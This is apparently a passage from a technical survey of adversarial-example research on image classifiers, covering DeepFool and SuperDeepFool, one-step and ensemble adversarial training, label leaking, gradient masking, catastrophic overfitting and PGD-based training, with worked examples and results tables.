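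Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took this as proof that an imprecise attack can lead to wrong conclusions. One possible reason is that FGSM became worse at finding adversarial examples in a network that had trained on them. Another is the choice of norm. Suppose an image has a score of 3 and training changes the gradient of a two-pixel linear classifier from (2.12, 2.12) to (3, 0.1). The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 1.00 before and after training, but the ℓ2 length of the sign step needed to reach it grows from 1.00 to 1.37, so robustness appears to increase by 37%.

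The ℓ∞ distance rose from 0.71 to 0.97, as FGSM correctly indicated, and the mistake is to report that rise as a gain in ℓ2. FGSM training could well produce such a change, since Lyu and colleagues showed that it roughly amounts to penalizing the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which falls from 4.24 to 3.1 in this example. Running the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool on the fine-tuned network would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave ℓ∞ results only for the networks before fine-tuning.

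Either way, if the DeepFool curve was closer to the truth, someone who relied on the FGSM curve would have been wrong about ℓ2 robustness. The evidence is one curve for one network. DeepFool's distances are also upper bounds on the true minimal perturbation, which could have changed differently even during the initial loss of measured robustness.

### DeepFool's own errors

One of DeepFool's inventors later examined how far its perturbations are from minimal. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023), a revised version of *Revisiting DeepFool*, starts from the fact that every minimal ℓ2 perturbation ends exactly on the boundary and meets it at a right angle.

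They tested whether DeepFool's perturbations were minimal by shrinking them for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. A minimal perturbation stops working if it is shortened at all, but DeepFool's mostly kept working until they had lost about a tenth of their length. They also tested whether the perturbations were perpendicular to the boundary by computing the cosine of the angle between each perturbation and the perpendicular, which is 1 for a perfect match. It averaged 0.89 on a small LeNet, but only 0.14 and 0.21 on two larger, modern networks. Those values correspond to angles of about 82 and 78 degrees, so the perturbations on those two networks ran almost along the boundary.

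Both faults appear in a classifier with the score f = 1 − x₁ − 4x₂² and the two-pixel image (0, 0.1). The gradient there is (−1, −0.8), so DeepFool brightens the first pixel more than the second. But the second pixel's influence grows as that pixel gets brighter, and at the end of the step the gradient is (−1, −4.55). The step goes far past the boundary, and DeepFool stops there because the label has changed.

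Once DeepFool has found a wrong label, SuperDeepFool adds a correction: it computes the gradient at that endpoint and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along the gradient. If the label reverts to the original, it runs DeepFool again from the new point and repeats the correction. A final line search shortens the perturbation until it just crosses the boundary. The table shows these steps for the example, without the extra 2%.

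| Stage | Perturbation | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | (0.585, 0.468) | 0.750 |
| DeepFool with line search | (0.371, 0.297) | 0.475 |
| SuperDeepFool before line search | (0.125, 0.569) | 0.583 |
| SuperDeepFool with line search | (0.083, 0.379) | 0.388 |
| True minimum | (0.099, 0.375) | 0.387 |

The line search removes DeepFool's overshoot but cannot change the perturbation's direction, so the perturbation is still 23% too long. On four real CIFAR-10 networks, a line search made DeepFool's perturbations 15% to 19% shorter. SuperDeepFool's perturbations were shorter still, and a line search shortened them by less.

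Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the median ℓ2 perturbations on several networks. These lengths are not divided by the size of the image. The last column gives the lowest figure from five other attacks, including the much slower Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
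| ImageNet, adversarial training | 1.36 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| MNIST, robust network | 5.31 | 1.37 | 1.26 |

DeepFool's figures are 1.7 to 3.9 times SuperDeepFool's, an error of the same order as the one Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found in FGSM on small images. The exact size of the error is uncertain, because *SuperDeepFool* reports DeepFool medians of 0.26 in one comparison and 0.19 in another for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network of the same design. SuperDeepFool needs little extra computation, using 25 gradient computations per image on the CIFAR-10 network compared with DeepFool's 14. It doesn't always find the smallest perturbation either. Another attack found smaller ones on the MNIST network, though it used 1,000 gradient computations per image compared with SuperDeepFool's 52.

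DeepFool's error also varies between networks, which affects comparisons of their robustness. On ImageNet, the median perturbation DeepFool finds is 4.4 times as large for the adversarially trained network as for the ordinary one, and with SuperDeepFool the ratio is 8.9. SuperDeepFool finds smaller perturbations for both networks, but the reduction is proportionally larger for the ordinary one, so DeepFool understated the benefit of adversarial training here.

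In another comparison, DeepFool overstated the benefit of max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained two network designs with and without max-pooling. The table shows how much max-pooling increased the median perturbation.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 125% | 86% |
| SuperDeepFool | 31% | 15% |
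| Four other attacks | 21% to 56% | 18% to 25% |

Max-pooling helps under all six attacks, but the effect looks several times larger with DeepFool than with most of the others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found the same fault in FGSM. The gains of 40% and 50% from 2015 are also in doubt, because they were measured only with DeepFool. The true gains might have been much smaller, or larger, as with the ImageNet networks.

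By the time of *SuperDeepFool*, testing had changed too. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on SuperDeepFool examples and noted that testing a model with the attack used to train it is not standard practice. So they also tested with AutoAttack, a popular set of four attacks, and compared their network with one that other researchers had trained on examples from a different minimum-norm attack. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.4, robust accuracy was 79.7% for their network and 73% for the other. At the usual budget of 0.5, the lead shrank to 68.1% against 67.5%, on 1,000 test images. Median perturbations were 37% to 49% larger on their network under four of the five minimum-norm attacks they tried, including SuperDeepFool, and no different under the fifth.

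Researchers who measure minimal perturbations now combine attacks instead of choosing one. Scionis and colleagues used seven attacks and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. DeepFool was not among them, although one of the seven still uses a linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary to set its starting budget.

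## One-step adversarial training and the false robustness it produced, from 2016

The experiments of 2014 and 2015 used small networks and mostly small images. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied one-step adversarial training to Inception v3, a large network that classifies ImageNet photographs. The trained network resisted one-step attacks almost completely but had little resistance to multi-step attacks. Researchers later traced this to the training, which can lower the loss by making the one-step attack generate weak examples instead of making the network robust.

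### One-step training on ImageNet

FGSM raises the loss for the correct label. Kurakin and colleagues mainly used a variant that takes the label the network considers least likely, y_LL, and lowers the loss for that label:

r = −ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y_LL))

They also tested with an iterated version, which changes each pixel by at most 1/255 per step and takes 20 steps when ε is 16/255.

Each training update used a batch of 32 images, with 16 replaced by adversarial versions computed for the network's current parameters. Each adversarial image had 0.3 times the weight of a clean one in the loss. The researchers found it important to mix both kinds of image in one batch because the network used batch normalisation, whose rescaling depends on the contents of the batch. Replacing all 32 images reduced accuracy on clean images from 77.6% to 76.3% and barely improved accuracy on adversarial ones.

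When ε was fixed during training, the network became robust only to perturbations of that size. Kurakin and colleagues therefore drew a new ε for every training image, between 0 and 16/255, with small values more likely than large ones.

The table shows top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring label is correct. Both networks reached about 78% on clean images.

| Budget ε | Ordinary, one-step attack | Ordinary, iterated attack | Adversarially trained, one-step attack | Adversarially trained, iterated attack |
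|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30.8% | 23.3% | 73.5% | 29.1% |
| 4/255 | 27.2% | 5.5% | 74.0% | 7.5% |
| 8/255 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 74.5% | 3.0% |
| 16/255 | 29.5% | 0.7% | 73.9% | 1.5% |

At a perturbation size of 16/255, adversarial training raised accuracy by 44 percentage points against the one-step attack but by less than one point against the iterated attack. Under an iterated version of FGSM, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one (23.2% against 25.9%).

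The one-step figures are suspicious even without the iterated results. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with ε. The adversarially trained network's measured accuracy rose from 73.5% at 2/255 to 74.5% at 8/255, so the attack at 8/255 missed adversarial examples within 2/255.

Kurakin and colleagues openly reported the failure against iterated attacks. They also tried training on iterated examples, without success, and suggested that this might need much larger networks. But they saw some protection against transfer attacks, because the attacks that defeated the trained network were the ones that transferred worst. Of the FGSM examples that fooled one Inception v3 network, 56% also fooled a second, compared with 13% for the iterated least-likely-label attack.

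### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing. The network classified 76.6% of the clean images correctly and 88.7% of the FGSM images at 8/255, so the attack raised its accuracy.

They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and a single gradient step produces a simple, predictable pattern. Suppose the network mistakes a clean photograph of a cat for a dog. FGSM alters the photograph to raise the loss for "cat", which leaves a different pattern than if the label were "dog". After training on many such images, the network can use the pattern as a clue to the correct label.

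Their remedy was to compute the perturbation without the correct label, using either the label the network predicts or the least likely one. With the least-likely-label attack in both training and testing, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% at 8/255. The least likely label was the better choice for training. A network trained with it had an accuracy of 76.2% under ordinary FGSM at 8/255. A network trained on FGSM examples computed from its own predictions had 40.9%, hardly better than the 37.9% of a network without adversarial training.

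Kurakin and colleagues also re-examined the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained in 2014. It also showed label leaking, but on at most 79 of the 10,000 test digits. The attack caused new errors on far more digits than that, so accuracy on adversarial digits stayed below clean accuracy and nobody had noticed the leaking.

Label leaking cannot explain the contrast between 73.9% and 1.5%, because the network in that comparison trained on perturbations computed without the correct label.

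### Two ways to lower the training loss

Tramèr and colleagues found an explanation in the training objective. Adversarial training is meant to reduce the loss under the worst perturbation within the budget. One-step training puts the one-step perturbation r₁ in its place and minimises the average of

J(θ, x + r₁(θ, x), y)

The perturbation depends on the parameters θ, because the attack computes it from the network's gradients. Training can therefore make this loss small in two ways. The network can become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget causes a high loss, or its gradients can become misleading, so that r₁ is a poor perturbation while much more damaging ones remain nearby. Tramèr and colleagues called the second outcome a degenerate minimum. A sufficiently flexible network can reach either outcome, so a low training loss does not show which one occurred.

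A classifier with one pixel shows how small a change this takes. Let t be the change to the pixel, with a budget of 0.1, and let the classifier output "cat" when its score f is positive. If f(t) = 1 + 20t, the gradient is 20 and FGSM darkens the pixel by 0.1, which gives a score of −1 and a wrong label. Suppose training changes the score to

f(t) = 1 + 20t − 30t·exp(−(100t)²)

The extra term almost vanishes once t is more than 0.02 from zero. But at t = 0 it changes the gradient from 20 to −10, so FGSM now brightens the pixel. The score rises to 3, and the logistic loss on the attacked image falls from 1.31 to 0.05. Darkening the pixel by 0.1 still gives a score of −1, so the original adversarial example still works.

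This is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer lead an attacker to them. Tramèr and colleagues looked for it in the Inception v3 network of Kurakin and colleagues. On 1,000 test images, the one-step attack reached an average of 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The multi-step attack may have missed the highest loss, so the true ratios could be lower. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one.

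The gradients in the adversarially trained network had an average norm of 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary one, so they had not vanished. They pointed in directions that were unhelpful to an attacker, as in the one-pixel example, because the loss was sharply curved close to each image.

Transfer attacks gave further evidence. The adversarially trained network had an error rate of 26.6% on one-step examples computed on itself and 36.3% on those computed on an ordinary Inception v4. Goodfellow and colleagues had seen a similar but much smaller gap on MNIST in 2014. The results also contradict the hope that one-step training would protect against transfer attacks, since an attacker can use one-step examples from an ordinary network.

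Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the network had learned to recognise the particular perturbations it trained on, or whether training had weakened the attack itself. They used the trained network's adversarial examples against networks that had no defence. These examples caused an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples from an ordinary Inception v3, so the perturbations had become weaker in general.

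A weak attack therefore does more harm in training than in evaluation. In the earlier example, a weak attack misled a researcher into choosing model M, which was less robust than model N. In one-step training, a similar selection happens at every update, because each update adjusts the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss under the attack. Even if the attack works well on the network at the start, training can move the parameters towards values at which the attack fails.

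### A random first step

If the misleading curvature is confined to the immediate surroundings of each image, an attacker can avoid it by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built an attack that does this. It first changes every pixel by α up or down at random, giving x′, and then takes an FGSM step of size ε − α from there:

x′ = x + α·sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α)·sign(∇J(θ, x′, y))

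They set α to ε/2. In the one-pixel example, the random step leads to t = 0.05 or t = −0.05. The gradient is 20 at both points, so the attack darkens the pixel by 0.05. From −0.05 it reaches −0.1 and succeeds, while from 0.05 it returns to the original image. In a photograph with many thousands of pixels, about half end up changed by the full ε in the useful direction, which is often enough for the attack to succeed.

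The table shows top-1 error rates at 16/256 for the least-likely-label version of each attack. The two-step attack computes two gradients, while the other two compute one each.

| Network | One step | Random step, then one step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
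| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

Adding the random step more than doubled the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3. A random step followed by a gradient step also did better than two gradient steps, although half of its allowed perturbation was random noise. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that this network's gradient at the original image was less useful than a random direction for finding adversarial examples. The random step raised the error rates of the ordinary networks too, but only by 6 to 10 percentage points.

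Tramèr and colleagues then trained an MNIST network on this stronger, randomised attack, and its accuracy under that attack was over 90%. Its accuracy fell to 18.0% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack that takes small FGSM steps and moves any pixel that has gone outside the budget back to the edge of it. The randomised one-step attack had exposed masking in another network, but training on it did not make this network robust to a multi-step attack.

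### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the adversarial examples come from two or three other networks that are trained beforehand and kept fixed. Updating the network being trained cannot weaken those examples, so its loss on them can fall only if it classifies them better.

They tested the result with 20 transfer attacks, computed on networks not used in training, and reported the highest error rate any attack caused.

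| Network and training | Clean images | White-box one-step attack | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with 2 fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with 3 fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
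| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

After ensemble training, Inception v3 appeared less robust when tested with the white-box one-step attack, but its robustness to transfer attacks improved by about seven points. The ratio of one-step to multi-step loss also rose, from 7% to 13% with two fixed networks and 18% with three, so there was less masking.

The method did not solve the original problem. White-box attacks that took several steps, or that began with a random step, succeeded about as often as on the network with one-step training. Ensemble adversarial training is therefore a defence against transferred attacks. In the opening round of a public competition in 2017, where attackers had no access to the defending networks, Tramèr and colleagues' network finished first of 70 entries, with 95.3% accuracy on a deliberately easy set of images. After they published the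 network, which allowed white-box attacks, another team's entry that added random changes to its input images kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack submitted.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Researchers had largely given up on one-step training when Wong, Rice and Kolter found a version that seemed to work (*Fast is better than free*, 2020). It was appealing because it was fast: FGSM needs one extra gradient computation per update, while a seven-step attack needs seven.

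Their version also begins at a random point, but it draws each pixel's change uniformly from the whole range between −ε and ε, whereas Tramèr and colleagues' random step allowed each pixel to change only by 0 or ±ε. The new version then takes an FGSM step of 1.25ε and clips the result to the budget. Over ten training runs on MNIST, networks trained with Tramèr and colleagues' attack had an average robust accuracy of 35%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs worked and others failed. Networks trained with the new version averaged 86%, with a standard deviation below one point.

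The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Wong and colleagues tested each network with 50 steps of PGD, repeated from 10 random starting points.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
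| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

For small MNIST networks, an exact solver could measure robustness without relying on any attack. It showed that 96.8% of test digits were safe at ε = 0.1 after random-start FGSM training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training. One-step training can therefore produce real robustness, at least on MNIST with small perturbations.

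The zeros in the table come from a sudden failure during training, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network first becomes moderately robust. Then, within an epoch or two, its accuracy under PGD drops to zero while its accuracy under FGSM rises. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded this in a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had exceeded the loss under FGSM by at most 5%, so the one-step attack had been almost as strong as the multi-step one.

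Accuracy under FGSM doubled just as the network lost its robustness, so anyone tracking only that figure would have thought the network had become more robust. Wong and colleagues recommended running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after every epoch, and stopping when accuracy under it suddenly falls. This preserves the network as it was just before the collapse, but with lower clean accuracy (71.1% in the table).

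### Why the random start helps, and when it stops helping

Wong and colleagues suspected that the perturbations in plain FGSM training vary too little. FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes and may become robust only at the corners of the allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running a ten-step PGD attack during training and then pushing every pixel of the result to the full ±ε. The trained networks had a robust accuracy of 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so training only on corner perturbations is enough if the attack finds good corners.

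They proposed instead that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. A shorter step stays closer to the region where the gradient predicts the loss accurately. With a step of 1.25ε and clipping, the perturbation's average ℓ2 length is about 0.89 times that of plain FGSM, so at ε = 8/255 it matches a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. If length explains the benefit, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start should do equally well. It reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for the full FGSM step, all with early stopping.

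This also explains why the random start fails at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255 without the random start and up to 9/255 with it, and at 10/255 robust accuracy fell to zero in both cases. In single runs on ImageNet at 6/255, accuracy under PGD was 0.1% with the random start and 20.6% without it. Training with a second gradient step can also fail. At 16/255, two-step PGD training gave an average robust accuracy of 9.9% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

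To measure how good a guide the gradient is, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined gradient alignment. It is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point η within the budget:

average of cos(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), ∇ₓJ(θ, x + η, y))

A gradient alignment of 1 means the gradient has the same direction throughout, so FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. In the network that collapsed around epoch 23, gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

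The same thing happened in a tiny network with a single layer of four filters, where they could find the parameters responsible. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting that filter's weights to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not identify any particular filters that caused the problem.

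The proposed remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as gradient alignment falls. At 8/255, FGSM training with GradAlign reached 47.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.1% for the random start and 50.0% for ten-step PGD training. At 16/255, it reached 28.9%, compared with zero for the random start and 33.2% for ten-step training. The penalty makes FGSM training about three times slower, which uses up much of the time that a one-step attack saves.

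A penalty on gradients could produce gradient masking, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the test at 8/255 with AutoAttack. Accuracy fell by 3.0 points with GradAlign and by 2.3 points with the random start. GradAlign was still more accurate, at 44.5% compared with 42.8%, so its gain is unlikely to have come from masking.

### Recent work on the cause

The collapse is less sudden than one measurement per epoch suggests. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes "abnormal" adversarial examples, on which the one-step attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, as in the one-pixel classifier. A few of these appear before the collapse, while the network still seems robust. The paper proposes a penalty that discourages them.

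Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM and saved its parameters every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. More frequent measurements revealed a warning sign in the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, when the cosine between the training perturbation and a PGD perturbation declined from 0.79 to 0.32. After the collapse, the training attack hardly damages the images, so the network is in effect training on clean data, which would account for the rise in clean accuracy.

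Pan also kept a running average of the parameters, which changes much more slowly and stayed robust throughout the event. Moving in a straight line from this average to the collapsed parameters changed the training loss by at most 7.5% in either direction but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Pan concludes that the parameters drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

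This differs from Tramèr and colleagues' account, in which training converges on the masked solution because the loss there is low. Pan found that the collapsed parameters had no better training loss than the average. The training set-up may make the change look smaller than it is, because it uses label smoothing, which trains the network to spread some probability over the wrong labels. At the stated strength of 0.4, on the usual definition, a perfect network would still have a loss of about 1.44, and one that guesses at random would have 2.30. A change of 7.5% is therefore a sizeable part of the range between them. It remains unclear whether training favours masking or merely does not prevent it, and the answer may depend on the set-up.

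*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern in the training data that a network learns to associate with a label. On this view, the one-step perturbation is the pattern, and the network responds to it instead of the image's contents. Label leaking fits this description well because the perturbation in that case reveals the correct label.

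### Recent remedies under a stronger attack

*SORA* (2026) groups many of the remedies by whether they add randomness, add a penalty to the loss or adapt the attack's step size. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) avoids the collapse without noise by adapting the training attack's norm, and its method takes 2% longer than FGSM training.

Such methods are hard to compare when each paper uses its own network and schedule. Pan and Yao (*FastAT Benchmark*, 2026) reimplemented more than twenty training methods and ran each three times under the same conditions. They kept the version of each network that did best under ten-step PGD on held-out images, so a collapse late in training would not necessarily ruin a method's score. The table gives their average results on CIFAR-10.

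| Training method | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 42.5% | 37.3% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with a random start | 48.3% | 43.1% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 52.9% | 48.0% | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 minutes |
| NuAT | 54.6% | 50.1% | 49 minutes |
| ELLE | 47.2% | 32.5% | 49 minutes |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged parameters | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 minutes |

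LIET is a one-step method that removes label information during training, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Both come within half a point of multi-step training under AutoAttack, in less than half the time. The ranking still depends on the test, as LIET scores 1.8 points higher than multi-step training under 50-step PGD but 0.5 lower under AutoAttack.

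ELLE, which encourages the loss to be locally linear, shows how much even a 50-step attack can miss. Its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.5% over the three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Two networks near 47% and one near 3% would produce these figures. If so, one network had almost no robustness, and neither the ten-step attack used to select it nor the 50-step attack used to test it showed how badly it had failed.

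In Pan's experiments, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% after the collapse, although ten-step PGD broke the network. A quick check like the one Wong and colleagues recommended can therefore miss a collapse if it uses too few steps.

Pan's remedy resets the parameters to their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images falls too far below its previous best. It requires a training method that keeps the average robust, and it fails with plain FGSM. Combined with penalties that keep the outputs on clean and perturbed images close, it reached 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and did not collapse in any of four runs. In the published results of the benchmark that Pan co-wrote, the same method without resets collapsed in half of its runs. The resets depend on ten-step PGD to detect a collapse, and ELLE's three networks averaged 50.7% under that attack.

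## Training against multi-step attacks and checking the result exactly, from 2017

A network trained against a one-step attack can lower its loss by weakening that attack, and the iterated training that Kurakin and colleagues tried in 2016 had not helped either. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained networks against PGD and measured substantial robustness under every attack they tried. Over the next three years, other researchers attacked two of these networks and reduced their measured robust accuracy by only a few percentage points. Exact solvers, whose results do not depend on any attack, confirmed on much smaller networks that this kind of training raises robustness.

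### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry and colleagues started from the nested problem that two groups had written down in 2015. The inner problem is to find the perturbation of each image that maximises the loss, and training minimises that maximum. A low maximum would guarantee robustness to every attack within the budget. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, so a worst-case loss below log 2 (about 0.69) means that the correct label keeps a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation.

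The guarantee holds only for the true inner maximum. Both groups in 2015 had considered it too hard to compute and replaced it with a single step. Mądry and colleagues also criticised the testing by one of those groups, Shaham and colleagues, who reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7. The true robust accuracy must be far lower, because a perturbation of that size can turn any image uniform grey.

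PGD starts from a random point within the budget and repeats a small FGSM step:

x⁰ = x + random noise between −ε and ε

xᵗ⁺¹ = Proj(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Proj moves any pixel outside the budget back to its edge, and the step size α is much smaller than ε.

The one-pixel classifier on which FGSM failed shows how PGD's random start and small steps help. The classifier's gradient has the wrong sign only when the pixel is within 0.0035 of its original value. If PGD starts at t = 0.05 and takes steps of 0.02, it moves to 0.03, 0.01 and −0.01, stepping over the range where the sign is wrong, and continues to −0.1, where the classifier gives the wrong label. If it starts at t = 0.06, it lands exactly on 0 and then alternates between 0 and 0.02 without succeeding. About four out of five random starts succeed, so an attacker who tries ten will almost certainly find the adversarial example.

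### Evidence that PGD was strong enough

A neural network's loss can have many local maxima within the budget, and PGD might stop at a poor one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, both in ordinary networks and in networks trained against PGD. The losses were much lower in the networks trained against PGD.

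The runs ended at different perturbations, about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the loss dipped on the straight line between any two of them. So the loss had many separate maxima of nearly equal height. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist, but conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would find any that were much higher. If they were right, a network that resists PGD would also resist all other attacks of this kind.

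This is good evidence that the starting point matters little to the final loss, but weaker evidence that PGD finds the worst perturbation. All 100,000 runs used the same loss function and the same kind of step, so a flaw in either would affect every run. A small difference in loss can also be enough to change the predicted label, and for some images the starting point did matter. On the paper's main MNIST network, using 20 random starts instead of one reduced accuracy under 40-step PGD from 93.2% to 90.4%.

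The shape of the loss curve during an attack also does not show how robust a network is. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every PGD step on 3,000 clothing images for each of several small networks. The average loss rose similarly on adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies.

### Why the gradient at the worst perturbation is useful

Training also has to find a change in the parameters that lowers the worst-case loss, and the worst perturbation itself changes with the parameters. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, says that this dependence can often be ignored. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image. If exactly one perturbation r* attains it, then

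∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ J(θ, x + r*, y)

Training can therefore find r*, treat the perturbed image as an ordinary training image and take the usual gradient step.

Suppose a network has one parameter θ, currently 0, and an attacker has only two possible perturbations, A and B. The loss is 2 + θ under A and 1.5 − 3θ under B. The table shows the effect of changing θ by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the loss on the perturbation used for training. In the last row, B's loss is 2 − 3θ instead, so A and B start with the same loss.

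| Situation | Trained on | New θ | New loss for A | New loss for B | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack finds the worst perturbation | A | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | falls from 2.0 to 1.9 |
| The attack finds the weaker one | B | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | rises from 2.0 to 2.1 |
| A and B are tied | A | −0.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 | rises from 2.0 to 2.3 |

The theorem covers only the first row. One-step training can fail as in the second row, where the loss under the attack falls from 1.5 to 1.2 while the true worst-case loss rises.

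The theorem requires a loss that varies smoothly with the parameters, but most neural networks contain ReLU units, which output max(z, 0) for an input z and so have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that training practically never lands exactly on a kink. A more serious difficulty is that PGD may return a local maximum. They reply that the theorem then applies to a smaller set of perturbations, within which that maximum is the highest point. The step lowers the loss on the adversarial example that PGD found, but as the second row shows, a worse perturbation outside the smaller set may become even more damaging.

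There is a further gap when several perturbations tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues state that a step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers φ, but they prove only that a step along the gradient raises it. The two statements are equivalent when there is a single worst perturbation, but the third row is a counterexample with two. This gap matters because the tightly clustered losses suggest that many distinct perturbations are almost equally bad.

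The theorem is therefore a reason to try the method, but the evidence that it works comes from experiments. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss under PGD fell steadily during training. However, one-step training also lowers the loss under its own attack, so tests with other attacks were needed to show whether the networks had become robust.

### Results and the role of network size

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers against 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.3. It classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. An ordinarily trained network of the same design classified 6.4% correctly under FGSM alone.

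For CIFAR-10, they trained against seven steps of PGD at 8/255 and compared two network sizes. In most layers, the wide network has ten times as many filters as the narrow one.

| Network and training | Clean images | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
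| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on FGSM examples showed label leaking. They were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, but PGD reduced their accuracy to zero. The networks trained against PGD lost only a few more points of accuracy when the attack took 20 steps instead of the seven used in training. They also passed the check that compares white-box with transfer attacks. On the wide network, the best white-box attack left 45.8% accuracy and the best transfer attack left 64.2%, as expected if the gradients are useful to an attacker. PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss function left 46.8%.

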